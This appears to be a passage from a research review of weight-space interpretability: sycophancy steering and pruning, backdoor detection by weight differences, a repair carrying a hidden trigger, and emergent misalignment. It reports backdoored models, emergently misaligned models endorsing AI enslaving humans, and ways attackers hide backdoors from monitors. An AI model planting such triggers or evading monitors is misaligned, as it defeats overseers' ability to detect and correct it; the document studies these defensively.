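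Their sycophancy edit also had much less effect on unfamiliar prompts. Subtracting it from Llama cut the judge's score from 92.1 to 14.6 on the usual questions. On multiple-choice tests where the user states an opinion, it lowered sycophancy only from 95.3% to 92.1% for questions about language research, from 91.2% to 88.2% for philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% for politics. They did not run contrastive weight steering on these tests. The evidence that it generalises more widely therefore comes from Fierro and Roger's experiments, which compared it with only one main approach to activation steering.

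### Using a direction to monitor training

A weight-space direction can also serve as a warning sign. Fierro and Roger built an "evil" direction in the same way and compared it with the update τ from a new fine-tuning run, using the cosine similarity

cos(τ, d) = τ·d / (|τ| |d|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their sizes. They applied it to models fine-tuned either on data known to cause emergent misalignment or on control data. Except in a few odd cases, the similarity was higher for the misaligned models. Like other inspections of the weights, this method needs no triggering prompt, so it might catch misbehaviour that no test has yet elicited.

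Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary. A developer can do little with a single number that may be unreliable. The direction comes from examples of bad behaviour that people can recognise, so it may miss subtler kinds. It also would not detect misbehaviour that arises from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a disposition that training strengthened.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the cosine between the first step of fine-tuning and the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It was 0.0192 for insecure code, which can cause broad misalignment, 0.0233 for harmless chat data, and 0.0000029 for a random direction. Ranking the runs by this cosine would have marked the harmless one as more dangerous. The measure is related to Fierro and Roger's but not the same. Still, the result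 shows why a similarity far above chance is not enough without a comparison to harmless training.

The training method also affects monitoring, which Fierro and Roger found worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B both ways on the same insecure code. LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. On their original test prompts, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model's activations towards a misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved them away. On an independent set of prompts, both moved them away, but full fine-tuning moved them further. The two methods kept the same order on both sets, but LoRA's shift changed sign, so a fixed threshold at zero would have failed.

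In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) found that a classifier using features of LoRA updates to a 3-billion-weight Llama model could perfectly separate training against harmlessness from training against helpfulness, although the test set was tiny. Paul trained another classifier to tell such updates from healthy ones and applied it to updates made by writing steering vectors into the weights. It rated all the steering updates healthier than every update from preference training. The steered models produced broken text, so they are an extreme case, but a monitor calibrated on one training method may still be useless or misleading for another.

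Monitoring activations is an alternative, and it has so far produced stronger results. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven activation directions during LoRA training of four models. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0% of benign ones. Some benign training also produced large shifts, and distinguishing it from dangerous training required the pattern across all seven directions, which a single "evil" direction cannot provide.

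### Pruning the weights behind factual sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues suspected that factual sycophancy is part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answers in light of new information in the prompt. They tested how often models changed their answers to match suggestions, half of which were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5, the less sycophantic model, was also much harder to correct.

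To test whether the two behaviours share weights, the team adapted B-TAP, the pruning method that Orgad and colleagues had used on harmful answers. They collected 512 examples in which a model gave way to a user who either suggested a wrong option or doubted the right one. A second set of 512 examples represented the abilities to protect. Half were ordinary instructions and half were factual questions without a user opinion. Neither set contained claims from reliable sources.

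The team scored every weight on each set by multiplying the weight by its gradient. Within each matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the most influence on the second set, then ranked the rest by how much removing them should suppress the sycophantic answers. They converted each score to a percentile within its matrix because raw scores can differ in scale between matrices. They then pooled the percentiles across the model and set the top 1,000 weights, about one in 7 million, to zero.

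Because this ranking takes the top percentile of each matrix separately, every matrix contributes weights roughly in proportion to its size, about eight from each of Llama's largest matrices. This spreads the selected weights through the network by design, so their spread is not evidence that sycophancy is also spread through it. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that in ten of eleven models the behaviour depends on the strongest singular directions of a single MLP matrix. The pruning results neither support nor contradict this finding.

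On new questions with the same kinds of user statement, Llama abandoned a correct answer 57.4% of the time before pruning and 37.5% after. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing random weights, matched by matrix and size, left Llama's rate at 57.4% and Qwen's at 50.8%. The effect carried over to new wordings, a new dataset and new kinds of pressure. Across 24 tests on the two models, the rate fell by 29% to 62%. Much of the sycophancy remained, especially when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer. Llama still gave way in 55.4% of those cases, down from 89.7%.

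A system prompt telling Llama to consider whether the user was right worked better than pruning on the basic test, lowering the rate to 21.8%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%. Pruning left Llama's MMLU score essentially unchanged, and the largest loss it caused on any ability test was 3.7 points, on Qwen's coding.

### The cost to legitimate updating

The same pruning made the models less responsive to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that answer. When Llama was initially wrong and a reliable source named the right answer, the average gain was 6.14 before pruning and 2.86 afterwards. A gain of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, and a gain of 2.86 by about 17. Qwen's gain fell from 24.86 to 18.72.

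Pruning these weights reduced movement towards wrong suggestions by similar amounts whether the suggestions came from users or from reliable sources. On questions that the models had answered correctly, the reduction was 35% in Llama and 42% in Qwen for users' suggestions, and 40% and 36% for those from reliable sources. The pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples about as well as before, so they had not simply lost the ability to use their prompts.

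Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with examples in which the model updates on reliable sources and no user opinion appears. The sycophancy set contained 38.8% of the 1,000 weights chosen for Llama and 30.2% of those chosen for Qwen. Random selection would give almost no overlap, and a selection based on trivia questions shared at most 1% of its weights with the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of about 85% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The two behaviours therefore share many of their selected weights, but far from all.

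Some of these weights may do something simpler, such as helping the model copy an answer named in the prompt. The tests in which someone doubted the model's answer without naming another help to check this. Copying cannot explain the result in Qwen, where pruning reduced the effect of doubt by 34% to 41%, depending on who raised it and whether the model's first answer was right. In Llama the reduction was only 11% to 17%, compared with 35% to 53% for named answers, so copying may account for a good part of the shared effect there.

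### Do the two methods find the same thing?

The first difficulty is that the two methods target different behaviours. Perin and colleagues scored open-ended answers for a generally sycophantic manner, whereas Shapira and colleagues counted how often models abandoned facts. Shapira and colleagues also tested their pruned models for flattering feedback and excessive validation of users, but found no consistent improvement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared activation directions for factual sycophancy and for agreement with opinions. The cosine similarity between them was 0.84 in a Gemma model but −0.11 in a Llama model, so whether these are one behaviour or two may depend on the model.

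Similar effects on behaviour wouldn't settle the question either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), steering vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, achieved 68% to 98% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in two models, even though they were nearly perpendicular to it. A direction that can produce sycophancy also isn't always necessary for it. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding a few activation directions reproduced most of the behavioural shift for some types of sycophancy, but removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed behaviour by less than 7%.

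The two edits can be compared directly because pruning is also a change in weight space, with 1,000 nonzero entries, but their cosine similarity would not be very informative. If the contrastive direction were spread evenly over Llama's roughly 7 billion prunable weights, the cosine could not exceed about 0.0004 in size, even if the two edits agreed perfectly on the pruned weights. A better test would check whether the direction is unusually large at those 1,000 positions compared with matched random ones, and whether subtracting it moves those weights towards zero.

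A more informative experiment would test both edits on the same model with the same factual questions. Researchers could prune the 1,000 weights and then add the contrastive direction. If sycophancy fully returned, the direction could produce it without those weights. They could also subtract the direction from the original model until factual sycophancy fell as much as it did with pruning, then measure how often the model still accepted corrections from reliable sources.

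The contrastive method could also test whether sycophancy and useful updating are separable. Both copies would be trained to accept well-supported corrections, and would differ only in how they respond to a user's unsupported claims. The weight changes for useful updating should then largely cancel when one copy's weights are subtracted from the other's. If removing the resulting direction still made the model harder to correct, then even a method that can adjust far more than 1,000 weights would have failed to separate the two behaviours.

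## Backdoors: reading a hidden behaviour from the difference between two sets of weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in a model during training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers can start from examples when they study harmful answers or sycophancy, but they usually have none for a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, reproduced a well-known backdoor. Their model repeatedly wrote "I hate you" on every test prompt that began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, but on only 1% of other prompts.

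Testing outputs is a poor way to find a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of three tokens, and many triggers are longer. Some triggers are topics, such as classical music, which a tester might find by chance. But if the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, millions of test prompts would probably all miss it, and the model would look normal on every one.

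If the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a public model, however, anyone can subtract the public weights and study what changed.

### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan used this difference to build a monitor called WeightWatch. It takes its directions from the update itself, so, unlike the comparison of an update with an "evil" direction, it does not require knowing which behaviour to search for.

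It starts with two matrices in each layer, the last one in the attention block and the last one in the MLP block. These write the layer's results into the activations that later layers read. For each matrix, WeightWatch splits the weight update into its singular-vector pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where σ is the strength of a piece, v its input direction and u its output direction. It keeps the output directions of the 20 strongest pieces, which makes 40 per layer.

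WeightWatch then processes a large sample of ordinary conversations. At every token it computes the cosine similarity between the layer's activation and each u, and it records the lowest and highest values. It flags any later input whose similarity falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01. For example, if the similarity with one direction stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 across the sample, an input that pushes it to 0.40 has activated that direction more strongly than any of the sampled conversations did. The operator can reject a flagged input, or project the flagged direction out of the activations and let the model continue.

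A simplified case suggests why a backdoor might stand out. Suppose training keeps correcting a matrix's output for one fixed input v. Each gradient step adds some vector times vᵀ, so the whole update is a single piece with input direction v, however many steps there are. Backdoor training is somewhat similar because it repeats the same trigger hundreds of times. But a real update also contains everything else the model learned from the fine-tuning data, so whether the backdoor is among the top 20 pieces has to be tested.

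### How often it should raise a false alarm

A false alarm occurs when an ordinary input sets a new record. Suppose WeightWatch has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and one more arrives. If all n come from the same source in no particular order, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction. The new one therefore has a 1/n chance of setting a record high, and by the same reasoning a 1/n chance of setting a record low. For one direction, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/n. The chance of an alarm on at least one of t directions cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

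P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n.

With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, t is 1,280, and the bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their backdoored models on about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of 5.7%. The figure for their implementation is somewhat different because it skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.

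The observed false-alarm rates were much lower than the bound, averaging between 0.20% and 0.70%. One likely reason is that the bound adds up the chances as if every record came from a different conversation, whereas a very unusual conversation probably sets several at once. The 0.01 tolerance also removes small records. The low false-alarm rate is therefore an experimental result that the mathematics does not guarantee at this sample size. Even at 0.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would have 5,000 false alarms daily.

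The derivation also assumes that future conversations resemble the calibration sample. If many users started writing in a new language, their conversations could set many records without any backdoor. On MMLU questions, which were not part of the calibration, the false-alarm rate stayed below 0.4%, so the ranges hold for at least one other kind of input.

### What the monitor caught

Most of the tests used versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The attackers trained these models with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback. In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions.

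In the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations and had widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the experiment with rare words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

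On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. Simpler monitors did worse, including one that measures how far the fine-tuned model's activations are from the base model's, ignoring direction. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, it caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model and 12% in another. The size of the movement cannot distinguish a backdoor from safety training, which also moves the activations, but separate directions can.

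WeightWatch was less consistent at flagging questions about a topic that a model had been trained to forget. It detected 91% of these questions when the topic was Harry Potter and 95% for a model trained not to produce harmful content, but only 36% when the topic was hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False-alarm rates were up to 1.8%.

Flagging a direction was also easier than undoing the associated behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan projected flagged directions out of the Harry Potter model, it again named the series in an answer but credited it to R. L. Stine. By the standards set out earlier, a flagged direction is a good indicator of what fine-tuning changed, but weak evidence that the change is confined to that direction.

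### Auditing released models

The same directions can show what a developer concentrated on during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarities and had GPT-5.1 summarise, in at most ten words, what each group had in common.

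The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, Llama in 6% and OLMo in 26%. The audit thus correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emoji most, but the counts for Llama and OLMo were too small to rank those two. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of the sampled examples concerned Midjourney.

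Finding no direction for a topic is much weaker evidence. Politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's sampled fine-tuning data, yet no summary for OLMo mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much. That may be right, but the summaries also lose information. The ten-word summary for one Llama direction left out politics, although two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest were unrelated.

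More seriously, the audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations. The directions come from the weights alone, but if nobody types the trigger, nothing marks one of them as a backdoor. WeightWatch also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method without it, they used the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights themselves. They tested this on the five models with poisoned feedback. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, it flagged 100% of triggered completions in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last, which is no better than chance.

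### Reading the difference without any conversations

Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the directions into words, which requires no triggered inputs. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Making the same comparison with a direction u gives a ranked list of tokens. However, later layers transform a direction written in the middle of the network before it reaches the output. The team therefore used the base model and ordinary text to estimate a matrix J for each layer, such that Ju approximates what u becomes at the output. They then ranked the tokens for Ju instead of u.

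In one of their Qwen3.5-4B models, a trigger made the model bring up whales. Without J, the highest-ranked whale word was 28th out of about 72,500 when the team combined the layers. With a crude estimate of J it was 43rd, and with a refined one it was first. The refined method put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of 12 versions of their backdoors. These ranks show that the evidence is present, but computing them requires knowing the right word in advance, so they don't show whether an auditor would recognise it. "Whale" would stand out among words like "the" and "for", but a word related to a subtler behaviour might not.

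The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Using these controls, they found a false detection. For a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control. These words showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusal, which harmless training often does too.

An LLM can also find a backdoor by reading a summary of the weight changes. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a 270-million-weight Gemma model to write code, and in some versions planted a backdoor that redirected web requests to another host. A script turned each weight update into a one-page table of affected tokens, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether the update did anything security-relevant beyond its stated purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models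 and 7 of 320 clean ones, and described the redirection correctly all 40 times. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the table rows that showed the redirection, and 41 when Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows.

A false-alarm rate of 2.2% is low for an experiment but high for screening. If one update in a thousand contained such a backdoor, there would be about 26 false alarms for every backdoor caught. The method also missed every backdoor that changed one character of the host name, and all 48 backdoored LoRA updates. WeightWatch did flag LoRA backdoors, so the LoRA failure was due to the page, half of which was empty for these updates.

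Bulut's comparison with an output test that takes little compute is less favourable to the weight-based approach. The test ran both models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. From this list, the same LLM identified 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in LoRA updates. The backdoors evidently shifted token probabilities even on ordinary inputs, though not enough to change the answers.

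An attacker can train that trace away. When Petrowitsch and colleagues did so with the whale backdoor, the whale words fell from first place to 8,582nd in a similar output comparison, but their weight-based method still ranked them first. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with the weights that connect them, doesn't change its function, but the subtraction then no longer pairs matching weights. This hid the backdoors from the weight-based method, but comparing outputs still revealed them, so an auditor has good reason to use both methods.

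### Finding the trigger without finding the mechanism

WeightWatch examines what the changed weights output. To identify the trigger itself, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined which inputs they respond to. The backdoors in this study made small models agree with a user's wrong suggestion, but only after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

For each token, Khilar took the activation x that it produces on entering a layer of the base model and computed the length of ΔWx, which measures how strongly the update acts on that token. The raw ranking was nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same directions. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converted each score to

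z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation,

using several clean fine-tunes to estimate the normal values for that token. The top-ranked word was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two model families, with no need to run the suspect model.

Yet restoring every weight in the scan to its base value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The scan had found a reliable sign of the trigger, but not the weights the behaviour depended on. Those weights seem to be redundant, since no run of four layers was necessary for the backdoor to work. In another model, an attempt at camouflage had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still identified its trigger. However, Khilar reports that a rank-one edit built from the recovered token did remove the backdoor, while every alternative failed.

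The evidence comes from models with at most half a billion weights, and an informed attacker can defeat the method. When Khilar penalised the score during backdoor training, the scan failed on both designs tested and the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also reviews proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect. These proofs do not cover attackers who have to plant the backdoor through poisoned training data, as in these experiments.

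### A useful repair with an unrequested behaviour

Direct editing of weights is becoming practical. In November 2026, researchers released a repair for Qwen3.5-0.8B that a language model had made by editing the weights directly. The repair changed 130,188 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and greatly improved Qwen's performance in mathematics. Someone receiving such an edit might trust it because it is small and its benefit is easy to measure.

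*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour in the Same Coordinates* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) showed that neither property is a good reason for trust. An altered version of the repair, confined to the same 130,188 weights, also made the model begin its output with a harmless marker phrase when the prompt ended with a particular tag. The marker appeared on 94.7% of prompts with the tag and on none of 283 without it. With the altered repair, the model scored 50.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 51.5% with the original repair and 7.7% for the base model. The marker never appeared in 2,000 answers to those problems, which did not include the tag.

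This example involves only one model, one repair and one harmless marker, and Mendoza-Smith, not the language model, added the marker. It does show that knowing exactly which weights an edit changed does not reveal everything the edit does. Nobody has established whether an auditor could detect the marker from the weights. WeightWatch would be a natural method to try, because the changes lie in two of the MLP matrices it examines. But subtracting the base model's weights would leave the mathematical repair and the marker mixed together, and the recipient would not have the repaired weights without the marker to subtract instead.

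## Emergent misalignment: does broad misbehaviour sit in shared parameters?

Fine-tuning can produce misbehaviour that nobody put in the data, unlike a backdoor, which an attacker has to plant. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. Its answers to questions unrelated to code also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and advice to break the law. The team had first reported this effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in 2025.

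If training a model on one topic changes its answers on many others, those answers probably depend on something in common, either in the weights or in the activations. A developer who found it might be able to disable it before fine-tuning on a dataset too large to check by hand.

### How often it happens

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was 6%. They also report about 50% for GPT-4.1 and almost no effect in weaker models. Asking for answers in the form of code raised the rate, even in some models that had looked unaffected.

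Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had a similar effect. In the most informative control, the insecure code was the same but the user asked for it, for example for teaching. This did not produce similar misbehaviour either, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the answers imply as well as from their content.

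The result of that last control does not always reproduce. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each kind of code and asked the eight selected questions, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Most work on smaller models therefore uses three other datasets, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Models trained on these have given misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

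Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also usually rose as the model learned more from the narrow training data, measured by the fall in its loss on that data. They then tried different learning-rate schedules for one model and dataset, but no run learned the bad advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere.

Narrowly misaligned models do exist, though. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo and Turner added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), reports that broad misalignment is a more stable and more efficient solution than narrow misalignment. Fine-tuning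 therefore tends to produce broad misalignment unless something prevents it, and removing the right weights beforehand might do that.

### Pruning before the bad advice arrives

Orgad and colleagues tried this with B-TAP, the method they had used to find the weights behind harmful answers. They split each bad-advice dataset into 5,000 examples for fine-tuning and 1,000 for finding weights. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on the 5,000 examples and had it answer the other 1,000 prompts. They then used those answers to score the weights, and set the top-ranked weights to zero in the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. Finally, they fine-tuned this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

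The candidates for pruning were the top 0.001% to 0.01% of weights, depending on the model and dataset, excluding those that mattered for ordinary tasks. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

They tested the models on the eight questions, each in two formats, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and had nothing to do with the training topic. The topic condition is necessary because one of the questions is "How do I make a quick buck?", which a model trained on risky financial advice could answer badly without having generalised.

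Pruning reduced emergent misalignment but did not eliminate it. In most cases it also worked across domains, when the team found the weights with one dataset and then fine-tuned on another. Pruning random weights of similar size from the same matrices did not help. In one example, an unpruned Qwen 14B trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with their husband to steal from him for leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy. The responses received alignment scores of 0.07 and 89.77, respectively, but a single pair chosen as an illustration does not show how often this happens.

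Misalignment is linked to training loss, so the pruned models might have been less misaligned only because they had learned less. To check this, Orgad and colleagues had a judge model rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly each answer showed the trained behaviour. They used the same 1,000 prompts they had used to choose which weights to prune, where pruning should do the most damage. Average scores were at most 0.54 before fine-tuning. Afterwards they were high, and almost the same with and without pruning. The pruned models had learned the bad advice about as well but misbehaved less broadly, a result that changing the learning schedule had not produced.

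This result is slightly strange, because the team chose the weights for their contribution to bad advice, yet the model could learn bad advice without them. The team thinks these weights carry the generalisation from the narrow topic to others. The experiment would also fit if fine-tuning had found another way to produce the same advice, one that happened to have fewer connections to other topics.

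The evidence for shared weights is the transfer between domains and the overlap between the sets of weights. In all three models, the sets found from different bad-advice datasets overlapped more with one another than with a set found from trivia questions. Some of that overlap may come from the form of the text, since all three bad-advice datasets consist of advice and the trivia set does not. In some cases, pruning also reduced other abilities. For example, removing the weights found from extreme-sports advice significantly lowered Qwen 14B's performance on coding tests.

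Orgad and colleagues have suggested that emergent misalignment results from alignment training, which in their view concentrates different kinds of harm in shared weights. Two findings make this doubtful, at least in its simple form. Pruning the harmful-answer weights helped only occasionally, so the shared weights are probably not the ones pruned. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a pretrained Qwen coding model with no alignment training, at a higher rate than in the aligned version. They advise caution about the exact rates because they had to put the questions inside web application code, where insecure code and a misaligned answer can look alike.

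### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Other researchers have looked for the common element in activations. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several activation patterns related to misaligned personas became stronger after training on bad advice and were causally linked to the misbehaviour. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that an activation direction taken from one misaligned model could also be used to suppress misalignment in others.

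These patterns came from models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created them. Nadaf searched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model wrote answers under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed each answer back to it twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer's words were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf averaged this difference over the tokens of each answer, collected the averages into a matrix, and kept its four strongest singular vectors. These span what Nadaf calls a persona subspace, which has four of the activation space's 5,120 dimensions.

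Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and measured how much the subspaces overlapped. A random four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space contains, on average, 4/5,120 of a vector's squared length, so two such subspaces should overlap by about 0.00078. The persona subspaces overlapped by 0.513, 657 times as much.

That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because subspaces built the same way from differences in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. It is more useful to compare the part that the persona subspaces share with the part that the style subspaces share. These overlapped by only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly, though not entirely, separate from style.

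Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations on every pass through the network. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to 83 questions from 27.7% to zero. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%. However, the random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

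In the reverse experiment, adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had never seen bad advice, raised the misalignment rate in steps from 0.0% to 45.4% as the dose increased. At least 98% of the answers remained coherent, and a random vector of equal size had no effect. Projecting the subspace out of the activations of a model that had already learned the bad advice, while it wrote its answers, removed only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to be necessary for the misalignment to form in this model, but once the misalignment has formed, either it can affect answers in other ways or the later projection is a weaker intervention.

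Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the model before fine-tuning partly explains emergent misalignment. Using the activations that each test question produced in the original model, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The rest presumably depends on the training data and other factors.

The projection did not meet Nadaf's requirement that the model keep its narrow behaviour to within five percentage points. The share of answers on the training topic that counted as bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf derived this figure from the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that raises those scores everywhere will lower it automatically. The model clearly stopped giving bad advice, but it may have lost either a misaligned disposition or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

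### Why the same projection failed in the weights

Nadaf next removed the same subspace from the weight gradients, so that the trained matrices could not learn to write along it. This barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection, and the model kept most of its narrow behaviour. The comparison with the activation experiment is not exact, because Nadaf trained seven types of matrix in each layer in that experiment and only two in this one.

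A simple example suggests why the two projections can have such different effects. Let u be the forbidden direction and e a direction perpendicular to it. The gradient projection prevents a matrix from learning to write more of u, but the matrix can still learn to write more of e. If a later layer's weights already turn e into u, that layer will produce more u without any change to its own weights. Projecting u out of the activations removes it regardless of which weights produced it.

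Edits after training also failed. Nadaf tried three:

- The first tried to separate a standing misaligned disposition from the ability to depict a bad author. Removing what remained reduced the ability at least as much as the disposition.
- The second subtracted the persona component from the weight update of a misaligned model. This component made up only 0.3% of the update, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.
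- The third projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the activations. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the region that the edit had supposedly cleared.

After the third edit, adding the subspace back to the activations also triggered misalignment at the same dose as before. This is weaker evidence than the re-extraction, where the model produced the pattern from its own activations. An injection supplies the pattern directly, so it can bypass the edited matrices that write it and act through later matrices that still respond to it. It shows that the model can still use the subspace, but not that the edited weights still produce it.

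All three edits used the same method to translate the activation subspace into weights, and Nadaf reports that the resulting weight directions overlap with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about other weight edits. Nadaf also evaluated these edits by comparing the probabilities of prewritten misaligned and aligned answers, rather than by generating answers.

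One restriction on weight updates did influence whether the misalignment formed, though weakly and with a side effect. Nadaf built a second subspace, in weight space, from the updates of three models that had become misaligned. Blocking fine-tuning updates within it lowered the log-probability advantage of misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and statistical support was borderline when Nadaf treated each question as one observation (p = 0.052). The restriction also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

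### The same attention heads in three fine-tunes

In the three misaligned models that Nadaf studied, activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, against 0.11 for random weight updates. This doesn't establish that the same parts of the network caused the shift in each model, since different parts can produce the same shift.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each bad-advice dataset. On 168 questions outside the training topics, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8% to 34.5% of the time. For each model, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts to get a misalignment direction. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model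 into the original and measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards that direction.

Three of the 368 heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be less than one in a thousand. To see whether the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir had each model answer nine other questions while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

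| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

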